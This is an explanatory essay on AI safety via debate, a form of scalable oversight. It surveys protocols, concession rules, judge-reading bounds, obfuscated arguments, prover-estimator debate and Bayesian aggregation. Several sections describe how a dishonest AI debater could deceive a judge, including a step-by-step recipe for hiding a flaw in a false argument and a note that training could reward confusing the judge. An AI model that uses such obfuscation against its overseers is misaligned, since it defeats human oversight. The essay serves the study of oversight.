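Both debaters write their arguments at the same time. Each argument gives two to four claims in support of a main claim, all within 250 characters. Because both debaters have to make a case, neither can spend the whole debate attacking. They then list objections to each other's arguments, again at the same time and within 250 characters each. An objection can target a single claim or the argument's structure, so the honest debater can challenge a misleading framing.

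Alice now has to concede or challenge each of Bob's objections, and Bob does the same with hers. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument it was aimed at. Challenging an objection is riskier, because the whole debate may then depend on it. In the example, Alice supports her figure of nine by claiming that there are five primes up to 10. Bob objects that there are only four, and Alice challenges his objection.

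The next round is about that objection alone. The debaters argue about the primes up to 10. Alice says that two of them lie between 5 and 10, and Bob objects that there is only one. If several objections are challenged, somebody has to choose which to pursue. The team hadn't settled on a method, so they let the dishonest debater choose, to make the test harder.

Each new round uses up one level of a fixed depth limit. When the debaters reach the limit, or no challenged objections remain, the debate goes to arbitration. The judge reads the last round, with the earlier ones for context, and decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with or without the objection, which decides the whole debate. Here the judge only has to check that 7 is the only prime from 6 to 10.

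Alice might have defended her claim by saying that "between 5 and 10" included 5, which would have made it true. Partly to stop debaters from changing what their words meant, the team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent. Once Alice had said 5 was excluded, her claim was false. If she had included 5, Bob could have objected that her smaller counts didn't add up to the larger one.

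The team thought this was their most promising set of rules, but they didn't yet believe it worked well. They wrote that their debate mechanisms still had many easy-to-find failures.

### What the judge infers from a concession

A debate can reach arbitration before using all its levels because both sides have conceded every objection against them. When this happened, the team told judges to conclude that they would probably have accepted each conceded objection if the debaters had argued about it, and that no other claim had an obvious objection they would probably have accepted.

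The judge therefore treats a debater's silence as evidence. If Alice claims that there are eight primes up to 20 and Bob doesn't object to one of her supporting counts, the judge takes this as a sign that he had no good objection. This doesn't apply when the debate has reached its depth limit, because Bob couldn't have continued even if he had wanted to. For the same reason, Christiano's rule tells judges to trust unchallenged claims only as far as the remaining time allows.

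Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that their instruction was wrong. A losing debater will raise weak objections, and a winning debater may concede them because a challenge puts the whole debate at risk. Suppose Bob is dishonest and has a 10% chance of winning. He thinks of an objection that the judge would accept 20% of the time if they debated it, so it's worth raising. If Alice challenges it, she wins 80% of the time. If conceding leaves her with an 85% chance of winning, she will concede. The judge then assumes that the objection was probably valid, when the chance was 20%.

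A more accurate instruction is hard to write because what the judge should infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, which in turn depends on what they expect the judge to infer. A missing objection can also mislead the judge, because a debater limited to 250 characters may not have room for a good one. Judges can reasonably treat a concession as some evidence, but "more likely than not" is too strong without a record of how often conceded objections turn out to be valid.

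### How much of a debate must the judge read?

The 2018 theorem assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power, so it allowed debates that an honest system could win only by searching every possible solution. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) removed this assumption for the honest side. In their protocols, the honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. If human judgements are consistent, the judge needs only a constant number of them, however long the solution is. One debater, Alice, writes out every step in advance. The other, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

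They also cover questions on which people disagree. In one example, Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of people would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob disputes this, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters. This is practical only if small errors in such estimates don't change the conclusion much. One wrong answer barely changes the average of many yes-or-no answers, but it would reverse a conclusion that depends on whether the number of yeses is odd.

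The drawback is that Alice has to write out an argument that people could check in full if they had time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice in their 2025 paper. Alice would have to explain every piece of her code well enough to answer any plausible criticism, whereas in a recursive debate she would have to explain only the part that Bob attacked.

A short check may still require a lot of reading if the judge has to follow the debate that led to it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure how much the judge must read. They consider a yes-or-no question $f$ about an input of $n$ bits, each a 0 or 1. The debate query complexity, $\mathrm{DQC}(f)$, is the smallest number of bits the judge must be allowed to read, from the input and the transcript together, so that the honest debater can always secure the right verdict.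 Only the judge's reading counts, so the debaters can write as much as they like.

The main theorem is

$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly}=\{f:\mathrm{DQC}(f)\le O(\log n)\}.$$

PSPACE is the class of problems from the 2018 theorem, and "/poly" means that the judge may also use a reference sheet of moderate length that is the same for all inputs of a given size. $O(\log n)$ means at most some constant times the logarithm of $n$. So if an efficient judge can settle a problem by debate, there is a debate that settles it in which the judge reads only a tiny part of what the debaters write.

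Suppose the question is whether the numbers 9, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 1, 6 have an odd total. The total is 42, but Alice claims it's odd. She has to say whether each of seven sums is odd or even: the four pairs, the two groups of four, and the total. Because the total is even, at least one of her answers must be false. If she says that 7 + 2 is even, she can then consistently say that the first four numbers have an odd sum, the last four have an even sum, and the total is odd.

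Bob points to 7 + 2. It takes three bits to name one of seven sums. The judge reads those three bits, Alice's entry for the sum, and the two input bits showing that 7 is odd and 2 is even. An odd number plus an even number can't be even, so Alice loses. The judge has read six bits instead of the eight needed to work out the answer alone. With 1,024 numbers there would be 1,023 sums, and the judge would read ten bits to find the disputed one and three to check it, which makes 13 instead of 1,024. In general, if $s$ simple steps with two inputs each are enough to compute the answer, then

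$$\mathrm{DQC}(f)\le \log_2 s+3.$$

The judge can't do much better, because at least 11 readings are needed if all 1,024 numbers matter. The judge can choose where to look next based on earlier readings, but ten readings allow only 1,023 possible places to look across all possible results, which is one too few.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to read only about 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. Their proof doesn't establish this for every problem, because the constant in $O(\log n)$ depends on the problem. The bound is 23 bits if the number of steps is about the size of the input, and 63 if it's the cube of that size. Even 63 bits is very little, but the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never misreads a step. The 2026 paper includes among its open questions whether real language models would need as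 little reading and whether the result holds when debaters have limited computing power. The number of bits is also a poor measure of a person's time. Checking whether 7 is odd takes a moment, while deciding whether a study has a clear flaw could take an afternoon, though each gives a one-bit answer.

### Arguments that don't depend on a single step

When a debate recurses, the judge considers only the line of argument that the debaters follow. This works for a proof, where one false step is enough to invalidate the whole argument, but it's less suitable for choosing a holiday. Suppose Bob has six good reasons for going to Bali and also makes a false claim about the beaches. If the debate narrows to the beaches, he loses, and the judge never weighs his six good reasons. Under OpenAI's rules he could avoid this by conceding the claim, but only if he realised in time that it was false.

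An argument can also be wrong as a whole even if no single step is wrong. Irving and colleagues give the example of a simulation with random events. Suppose Alice has to report a typical run of 1,024 coin tosses and reports heads every time. Bob can ask about any toss, but heads is a plausible result for a single toss. Here he could point to the total, since nobody would expect 1,024 heads in a row. Irving and colleagues doubt that every case has such an obvious giveaway, and they leave the problem open.

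*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows how the strength of a case affects what a single check can prove. Suppose a judge will accept a claim if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers meet this test. If the claim is false, no more than 49 can meet it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If Alice instead says that only 50 papers meet the test, one error is enough to overturn her majority, but Bob may have to check all 50 to find it.

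Their protocol therefore gives Bob a second way to win. Instead of choosing one of Alice's supporting claims to dispute, he can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. They measure sensitivity with a number $\rho$, where Bob's chance of catching a lie is $1/\rho$. In the two-thirds case, $\rho$ is 4. If checking a paper requires another argument of the same kind, his chance falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 16, and with three levels it is 1 in 64. The number of debates needed to catch a lie reliably grows roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of levels. That can still be far fewer than the 970,299 checks needed to cover all 99 claims at each of three levels. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better in general if verdicts are its only source of information about human judgement.

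Under the protocol, a debater still loses if one supporting claim is shown to be false. If Bob finds that Alice has misread one of her 66 papers, she loses, even though the other 65 would be a comfortable majority. She also loses if exactly 50 papers support the claim and she has no more robust way to argue for it. Li and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that people should distrust any argument that relies on many fuzzy judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. That seems reasonable when nobody can be sure how to read each paper, but it means that debaters can't win when defending some true claims.

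## What if a false argument has a flaw that nobody can find?

Recursion breaks down when the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the error. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could often cause this by making an argument that is too large to search and has a fatal error somewhere inside it. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the error is. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

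### Hiding a flaw from both sides

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to code-breakers. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so it must have smaller factors, but nobody knows a feasible way to find them. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that at least one of these subclaims is false, but he can't always tell which. If he could, he would be able to factor the number by repeatedly halving the range.

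Alice can make the same complaint about Bob. He supports his answer with a proof that the test is reliable, and she says that one of its steps must be wrong, though she can't tell which. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error but can't point to it. Any step the judge checks will be correct if it comes from Bob's argument, and almost always correct if it comes from Alice's.

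Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate in practice. Bob might persuade the judge that an error in a short proof would be much easier to find than a factor of a huge number, so Alice's failure to find an error should count for more. Their physics puzzles worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every puzzle they had been studying, and these arguments looked like honest ones.

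They also gave a recipe for hiding the flaw in a false argument. Suppose Alice has to defend a claim F that both debaters know is false. She picks another claim, A, which neither can settle and which is about 50% likely to be true. She asserts A and that F follows from A. If A is false, her first assertion is false, and if A is true, her second is. Exactly one of the two is therefore false, but neither debater knows which. She can split each of them in the same way to get four assertions, still with only one false. After seven rounds of splitting there are 128, each more than 99% likely to be true. In a real debate, A also has to sound relevant, and it has to help Alice's case if the judge accepts it. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes later wrote that the recipe might not work for every false claim.

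The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano diagrammed two honest arguments about the physics puzzles, and each diagram had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in. To side with the honest debater at the end of the debate, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unrealistic.

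An honest debater may also know the answer without having a short argument for it. An experienced physicist can see that a solution is wrong because it resembles other wrong solutions. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more claims than they could prove step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time. One commenter suggested that Bob start a debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but pointed out that Bob's only reason for calling it obfuscated might be a feeling that Alice's approach makes the problem messy.

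Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust a large argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw. So the argument must be fairly small, or robust enough that it would take many errors to make it wrong.

### One false claim in a hundred

Suppose Alice says that a program works and supports this with 100 subclaims, one for each file. Exactly one file has a bug. Both debaters have seen enough similar programs to be sure that this one is faulty, but they can't tell where. If Bob, the critic, has to name the faulty file, he succeeds 1% of the time. If each file has 100 functions and he has to name the faulty function, he succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, so he would lose almost every debate even though he is honest.

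Bob could instead say that he actually believes each file is 99% likely to be sound, but this doesn't tell the judge whether the program works. If exactly one file is faulty, the chance that all 100 are sound is 0. If the files fail independently, the chance is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If they all depend on one library that has a 1% chance of being broken, and nothing else can go wrong, the chance is 99%. Bob would give the same 100 probabilities in all three cases.

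The joint distribution matters here. It gives a probability to every combination of sound and faulty files. Barnes and Christiano accounted for it by making each probability conditional on the opponent's earlier claims. Bob would say that file 1 is sound with probability 99/100, that file 2 is sound with probability 98/99 if file 1 is, and so on. For file 100, he would give a probability of zero if the other 99 are sound. Multiplying these probabilities gives zero, which matches his belief that the whole program has no chance of being sound.

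Debaters who state probabilities also need to be scored differently. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever was closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters with a rule that heavily punishes confident mistakes. If each debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true, the honest debater does better, averaging about −0.10 to the dishonest one's −0.18.

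### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues built their 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, around probabilities like these. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob only has to give reasonable probabilities, without finding the flaw, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

Alice begins by answering a yes-or-no question, and Bob says how likely it is that the answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

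1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution over all the ways in which the subclaims could be true or false.
4. A trusted random process draws one combination from Bob's distribution, and a rule agreed in advance determines whether the current claim would be true in that case.
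5. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round. Bob's distribution already implies a probability for it, and he is held to that number.

In the last round there is no draw, and the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

Let $p$ be Bob's probability for the current claim. Let $m$ be 1 if the draw (or, in the last round, the judge) makes the claim true, and 0 otherwise. Let $a$ be 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high", and 0 if she said "about right". Alice's reward for the round is

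$$w\,a\,(m-p),$$

where the weight $w$ grows from round to round. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers. Suppose Bob says that a program is 70% likely to work, but his distribution for the files has them all sound only 40% of the time. If Alice said that 70% was too high, she earns $0.3w$ on average. She is paid for predicting how Bob will contradict himself.

The random process also draws a yes or no using Bob's first probability, and Alice gets a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer. With two rounds of splitting and a growth factor of 4, the weights are 1/64 for the opening reward, 1/16 and 1/4 for the two rounds, and 1 for the judge's decision.

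### Two rounds with a hidden bug

Suppose Alice claims that the program with the hidden bug works. Bob gives this a probability of 0%, so she gets no opening reward. She says that 0% is too low.

In the first round, Alice claims that each of the 100 files is sound. Bob's distribution has 100 equally likely combinations, each with one faulty file. The program fails in all of them, which is consistent with the 0% chance he gave it of working, so Alice earns nothing. She then picks one file, which has a 99% chance of being sound under Bob's distribution. The file probably is sound, in which case Bob is off by one percentage point.

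In the second round, Alice says that 99% is too low and splits the file into 100 functions. Bob gives a 99% chance that they are all sound and a 1% chance that exactly one is faulty. Alice usually gains 0.0025, but one time in 100 she loses 0.2475, so on average she gains nothing. She picks one function and says that Bob's 99.99% probability that it is sound is also too low. The judge nearly always finds that the function is sound, and Alice gains 0.0001. One time in 10,000 the judge finds the bug and she loses 0.9999, so her average gain is again zero.

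Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the general case, in which there are $q$ subclaims and Bob's probability is off by about $1/q$ after one round and $1/q^2$ after two. Hiding the flaw deeper therefore makes Bob's error smaller and gives Alice less to gain, whereas in ordinary recursive debate it helps her.

Bob's use of a joint distribution matters because, if he had treated the files as independent, all 100 would have been sound in 37% of the draws, contradicting his opening 0%. Alice would then have earned about 0.023 in the first round, more than the 1/64 (about 0.016) she could expect for an honest answer.

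Bob would also be at a disadvantage if Alice secretly knew where the bug was. She could follow it to the faulty function, say that 99.99% was too high, and receive 0.9999 for exposing a flaw in her own program. Irving explained in the comments on the post that the protocol assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He said that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to use arguments that Bob can't defend against.

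### Why Alice can't beat Bob's probabilities

Bob's probabilities must be computationally indistinguishable from the truth, which means that Alice, with the computing power she has, can do at most slightly better than chance at telling real answers from answers drawn at random from Bob's distribution, averaged over many questions. Bob can meet this standard without being right about each file.

Suppose Alice notices that long files have more bugs than Bob's probabilities imply. She could exploit this by picking long files and saying that his probabilities are too high. But Bob can use the same pattern to correct himself. In the proof, Bob starts with a uniform distribution, looks for a pattern Alice could exploit, adjusts his probabilities to remove it, and repeats. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this process must end after a limited number of corrections. Bob can consult copies of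 Alice's strategy as he works, so he needs only a limited amount of computing power beyond hers.

The number of corrections depends on how many combinations Bob has to consider, which is $2^q$ for $q$ subclaims. The proof's bound on his computation includes a factor of $q2^{3q}$, which is 128 for two subclaims, about 11 billion for ten, and about $2\times10^{92}$ for a hundred. The program with 100 files therefore shows how the rewards work, but Bob could never follow the proof's strategy on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat $q$ as a small constant and leave open whether a strategy that needs less computation exists.

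### When an honest prover can win

Bob may be the dishonest one. Suppose Alice is defending the claim about the 99 papers again, and 66 of them really do support it. Bob gives her claim a probability of 0%. To stay consistent, he has to deny the majority in every draw by wrongly rejecting at least 17 of the 66 papers. On average, he therefore gives each supporting paper at least a 26% chance of not supporting the claim, and Alice picks the paper he is most wrong about.

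Bob's error has fallen from 100% to about a quarter, but the weight on the reward has quadrupled. If Alice can support the claim about that paper equally robustly, his error falls to about 1/16 in the next round. The judge then rules on what remains, with a weight of 1. Alice earns about 1/16 in total, compared with the 1/64 she would have earned if Bob had been honest, so Bob has lost more by lying than he gained.

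This works because Alice's argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being judged wrongly, with any pattern of correlation between the errors. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr(\text{wrong conclusion})\le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

Li and colleagues use the same $\rho$ to measure sensitivity. It is about 4 for the 66 papers, so small errors can grow at most about fourfold at each step. The weights in the protocol grow by the same factor.

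The main theorem has two parts. Let $d$ be the number of times that the debate splits a claim. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is $\rho$-stable, she can secure an average reward of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}},$$

however much computing power Bob has. If she answers only a fraction $c$ of questions correctly, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to

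$$\frac{c}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computing power. The limit on a dishonest Alice holds even if her arguments are unstable. Instability can stop a true claim from winning, but it doesn't make lying pay.

The difference between these rewards can be very small. With $\rho=4$ and $d=2$, an honest Alice earns 1/64, and one who is right 80% of the time earns at most 1/80 plus the margin. To guarantee that Alice is right more than 95% of the time at equilibrium, the proof sets $\eta$ to about 0.00016. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of $1/\eta^2$, or about 41 million. The result also requires that stability fail on at most about 0.016% of questions, which is demanding outside carefully chosen problems.

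The 2025 version of the theorem contained an error because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Three of its authors found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 version, which uses the overall probability of each subclaim. The guarantee for the judge still holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy still depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues remove both limitations with a protocol in which Bob may object that an argument is too sensitive. Honesty is then the best strategy on each question, whatever the opponent does. But the protocol covers the same kinds of problem, so it doesn't help with unstable arguments.

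### Arguments that are too fragile

Suppose the program has no bugs and Alice honestly says so. Bob can claim that exactly one of the 100 files is faulty and that he doesn't know which. His distribution agrees with his opening 0%, yet he is off by only one percentage point on each file. If he does the same with the functions, the judge eventually checks a function he called 99.99% sound and finds that it is sound. Alice then earns 0.0001 in the whole debate, compared with 1/64 if Bob had been honest.

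Bob has used the same distribution that protected him when the bug was real. The judge cannot tell from the debate whether he is an honest critic facing an obfuscated argument or a dishonest one attacking a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to let the fragile argument lose in both cases.

Any argument in which every step has to be right has this problem. If it has $q$ subclaims at each step, $\rho$ equals $q$. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example, but many calculations in physics and legal cases that depend on an unbroken chain of custody have the same structure. The theorem still applies if developers set $\rho$ equal to $q$, because stability is a matter of degree, but the theorem is no longer useful. A proof with 1,024 steps, split in half ten times, would earn an honest Alice a reward of 1/2,048, so the training signal would be about as weak as if the judge checked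 one step at random.

Barnes was impressed by the technical work, but commented on the post that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had described in 2020. She had always seen the problem as how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting both. She thought the result shouldn't change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods.

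An honest debater may be able to find a more stable argument. Instead of claiming that every function in the program is correct, Alice could give the results of many overlapping tests, so that the case for the program survives if a few of the tests are poor. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that a stable argument always exists when there are enough independent pieces of evidence, because Alice can rely on a majority of them. But the judge needs some reason to think the evidence is independent. Three newspaper reports, for example, are not independent if they all came from one news agency. Barnes thinks the debaters in her experiments could perhaps have made their arguments more stable by using independent evidence.

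For claims that do depend on every step, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove the mathematical parts in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. That seems sensible for software and mathematics, but it wouldn't help with a long informal argument about an iceberg.

The judge's biases can also be a problem. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, asked what would happen if people always found claims with a negative tone less likely. Alice writes and picks the subclaims, so she could use this bias to force Bob either to disagree with the judge or to contradict himself. Irving replied that systematic human bias was a big issue and could make the judgments unsafe before the choice of protocol mattered.

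### Can AI models learn to play this way?

The theorem shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not how to train him to use it. Finding each correction in the proof requires the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that debate is meant to settle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the procedure can't be run, and suggest training Bob several times for each update to Alice so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* shows more generally that competing debaters can never learn to solve some problems from the judge's verdicts, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

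In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first full test of prover-estimator debate with language models. Two copies of a small Llama model (one billion parameters) debated reading-comprehension questions about long passages, and a stronger AI model stood in for the human judge. The researchers trained the debaters for up to 100 rounds, updating the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round.

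Neither model clearly learned anything. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover barely changed from the original model, so a prover with no training would probably have done about as well. Results were similar for models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

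Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, and say it isn't just a matter of scale. Their evidence for this is weak. Their largest model was small by current standards, and they list model size and short debates among the likely reasons for the failure. They also trained the estimator on a stronger model's verdicts about its subclaims, whereas the protocol rewards Bob according to how well he does against Alice. Most importantly, they didn't give the models arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. They say their results don't refute the theory. No published experiment seems to have tested whether prover-estimator debate can defeat an obfuscated argument.

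### Letting the debate end undecided

A simpler response to an obfuscated argument is to let the judge leave the debate undecided if neither debater gives a complete and convincing argument. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a research plan, shared with New York University, that takes this approach. Two debaters defend assigned answers in an ordinary conversation, and the judge considers the whole exchange instead of following one disputed claim.

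In the program example, Alice can't show that all 100 files are sound, and Bob can't show which one is faulty. A judge who has to choose might side with Alice, because every file checked so far was fine. Letting the judge abstain avoids that mistake, but an honest Alice with a working program and the same long argument would also get no verdict. Under the Anthropic plan, some questions would take a great deal of effort to settle, and others may become impossible. If people most need help with those questions, accurate verdicts on the rest may have limited value.

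Abstaining also affects training. In Anthropic's experiments, the reward was the difference between the judge model's scores (logits) for the two answers, which equals the logarithm of the odds. If the judge is 90% confident in Bob's answer, Bob gets $\log(0.9/0.1)\approx 2.2$ and Alice gets −2.2. If the judge is evenly split, both get zero. Developers could therefore use a lot of computing power on hard questions and get almost no training signal from them.

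A 50–50 verdict also gives a losing debater something to aim for. If Alice is defending a false answer and would normally score −2.2, an obfuscated argument that leaves the judge at 50–50 raises her score by 2.2 and lowers Bob's by the same amount, although he was right. Training could therefore make models better at confusing the judge, even if the judge never endorses a false answer. The experiments don't show whether this happens, because the judge had to pick one of two answers every time.

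Developers could discourage obfuscation by making Alice lose whenever her argument is too long to resolve. That would put the burden of proof on her, much as prover-estimator debate does, but it would also penalize her for long honest arguments. Developers could instead let Alice choose her answer, so that when she knows the truth, she can score 2.2 by defending it instead of settling for a draw. But she would have little reason to be honest when the only argument for the truth is too long for the judge to follow, because the true answer and the false one would both end in a draw.

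## How much should each argument change the judge's belief?

Many debates have no single claim that settles them, so the judge needs some way to combine the reasons. For example, Bob may have six modest reasons for choosing Bali, while Alice has two strong ones for choosing Alaska.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a credence on new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it's false. A judge who thinks both equally likely has odds of 1. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it's false. The judge multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn. For a claim $H$ and evidence $E_1,\dots,E_n$,

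$$\frac{P(H\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}{P(\neg H\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid \neg H)}\times\dots\times\frac{P(E_n\mid H)}{P(E_n\mid \neg H)}.$$

Suppose the judge has no idea whether the expedited passport service really takes two weeks. Bob shows three travel websites that say it does. The judge thinks a website is three times as likely to say this if it's true, so each has a ratio of 3. Alice shows a letter from a traveller who waited a month. The judge thinks such a letter is four times as likely if the claim is false, so its ratio is 1/4. The odds are then

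$$1\times3\times3\times3\times\tfrac14=6.75,$$

which is a credence of 6.75/7.75, or 87%.

Alice then shows that all three websites copied the same press release. Once the judge has read the first website, the other two would match it whether or not the service takes two weeks, so their ratios are 1. The odds fall to 3/4 and the credence to 43%, so the judge now thinks Bob's claim is probably false, even though all three websites still support it.

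The formula assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that if the judge supposes the claim is true, or supposes it is false, seeing one piece makes the others no more or less likely. Many cases fall between independence and copying. If the second and third websites had done some checking of their own, the judge might give each a ratio of 1.5, which would make the credence 63%. In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to give a joint distribution for a similar reason.

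The judge can't tell from the websites alone how much evidence they provide together, but Alice has a reason to look for the press release. The ratios are also guesses. If the judge had given each website a ratio of 2 instead of 3, three independent websites would have produced a credence of 67%. Bayes' rule is therefore more useful for catching mistakes such as double counting than for producing a precise verdict.

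### What the debaters leave out

Debaters choose what to show, and the judge has to allow for that. Suppose Bob recommends a hotel in Bali that has ten independent reviews. Each review has a 75% chance of being favourable if the hotel is good and a 25% chance if it's bad. Three favourable reviews picked at random would have a combined likelihood ratio of 27, which would raise the judge's belief that the hotel is good from 50% to 96%.

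But Bob picked these reviews because they were favourable. A good hotel nearly always has at least three favourable reviews out of ten, and a bad one does 47% of the time. If the judge learns only that Bob could find three favourable reviews, the ratio is about 2.1 and the credence is 68%.

It also matters how many reviews Bob could have shown. If he had time for all ten and stopped at three, the judge should suspect that the other seven are unfavourable. The ratio is then 1/81, and the credence falls to about 1%. So the same three favourable reviews can be strong evidence either for or against the hotel. An opponent makes this easier to judge, because Alice can show the bad reviews herself if the debate is long enough.

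### Why the best reply depends on what it answers

In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), the economists Glazer and Rubinstein asked how a listener should judge a debate that is too short for all the evidence. In one example, an expert has written a report for each weekday on which of two television channels was better that day, and the channel that won at least three days is better overall. Alice argues for channel A and Bob for channel B. Both have all five reports, but each can show only those that favour their own side. They can't forge reports, and the listener has time for only two.

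Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of the 32 possible patterns of results lead the listener to the wrong channel, assuming that both debaters play as well as they can.

If only Alice speaks and any two reports of good days are enough to win, she wins wrongly in all ten patterns where she has exactly two good days. The listener can reduce this to four patterns by requiring both reports to come from Monday to Wednesday, or both from Thursday and Friday. Alice still wins whenever she should, because any three good days include at least two in the same group.

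If Alice and Bob each show one report at the same time, the best rule makes five errors on average. If Alice shows one and Bob then replies, the best rule makes only three. With the days of the week standing for the five pieces of evidence, one such rule is:

| Alice shows | Bob wins only if he replies with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
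| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

The rule treats days differently even though they count equally, and it works because the listener can also learn from Bob's reply what he couldn't say. Suppose Alice shows Monday and Bob replies with Wednesday. He would have won by replying with Tuesday, so Tuesday must favour Alice. She now has two days and needs only one of the remaining two, which gives her a 75% chance of being right. Bob would have won with the same Wednesday report if Alice had shown Tuesday.

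Under this rule, Monday and Wednesday don't defeat each other, so whoever speaks first wins that exchange. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model has at least one pair like this. A judge who gave every argument a fixed weight could not follow such a rule.

People seem to reason somewhat like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students how to answer a report about Tuesday when the reports for both Wednesday and Thursday were in their favour. About 69% chose Wednesday. Another 38 students had to counter evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok by citing improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that listeners would take the choice of any other city as an admission that the evidence from Manila favoured the opponent. They present these surveys as support for an intuition and say that more experiments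 are needed.

In AI debates, the judge's inference depends on a rule that the debaters also know. If Bob doesn't know that Tuesday is the expected reply to Monday, the judge learns little from his choice of Wednesday. A rule that is easy to state may also work badly. When Glazer and Rubinstein required a debater to answer an Asian city with another Asian city, and a non-Asian city with another non-Asian city, the number of errors rose to seven, compared with four under the best rule with only one speaker.

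A small change to the game removes all the errors. Alice names three days that she says favour channel A, and Bob wins if he can show that one of them doesn't. The listener reads at most one report. Glazer and Rubinstein set this version aside because they wanted to study arguments and replies. But it is much closer to the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, since Bob has to refute a claim too large for the judge to check.

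### When short debates find the truth

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a similar model for AI debate. In their "feature debate", the world is a long list of facts, and the question has an answer between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Both debaters know every fact. They give their answers at the same time and then take turns revealing one fact each, for $N$ rounds. They never lie, because the model assumes the judge could check any lie the opponent pointed out.

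The judge starts with accurate probabilities and ends with a belief $b$ about the answer. If the debaters answered $a_1$ and $a_2$, the first debater's reward is

$$|b-a_2|-|b-a_1|,$$

and the second gets the opposite. If Bob answers 0.8, Alice answers 0.3 and the judge ends at 0.7, Bob earns 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The judge has one built-in weakness, which is to treat the facts as if they had come up by chance, ignoring that the debaters selected them.

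The honest answer wins if either debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact. If there is even one more relevant fact than a debater has turns to reveal, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey therefore looked for kinds of question where a short debate still produces a good answer.

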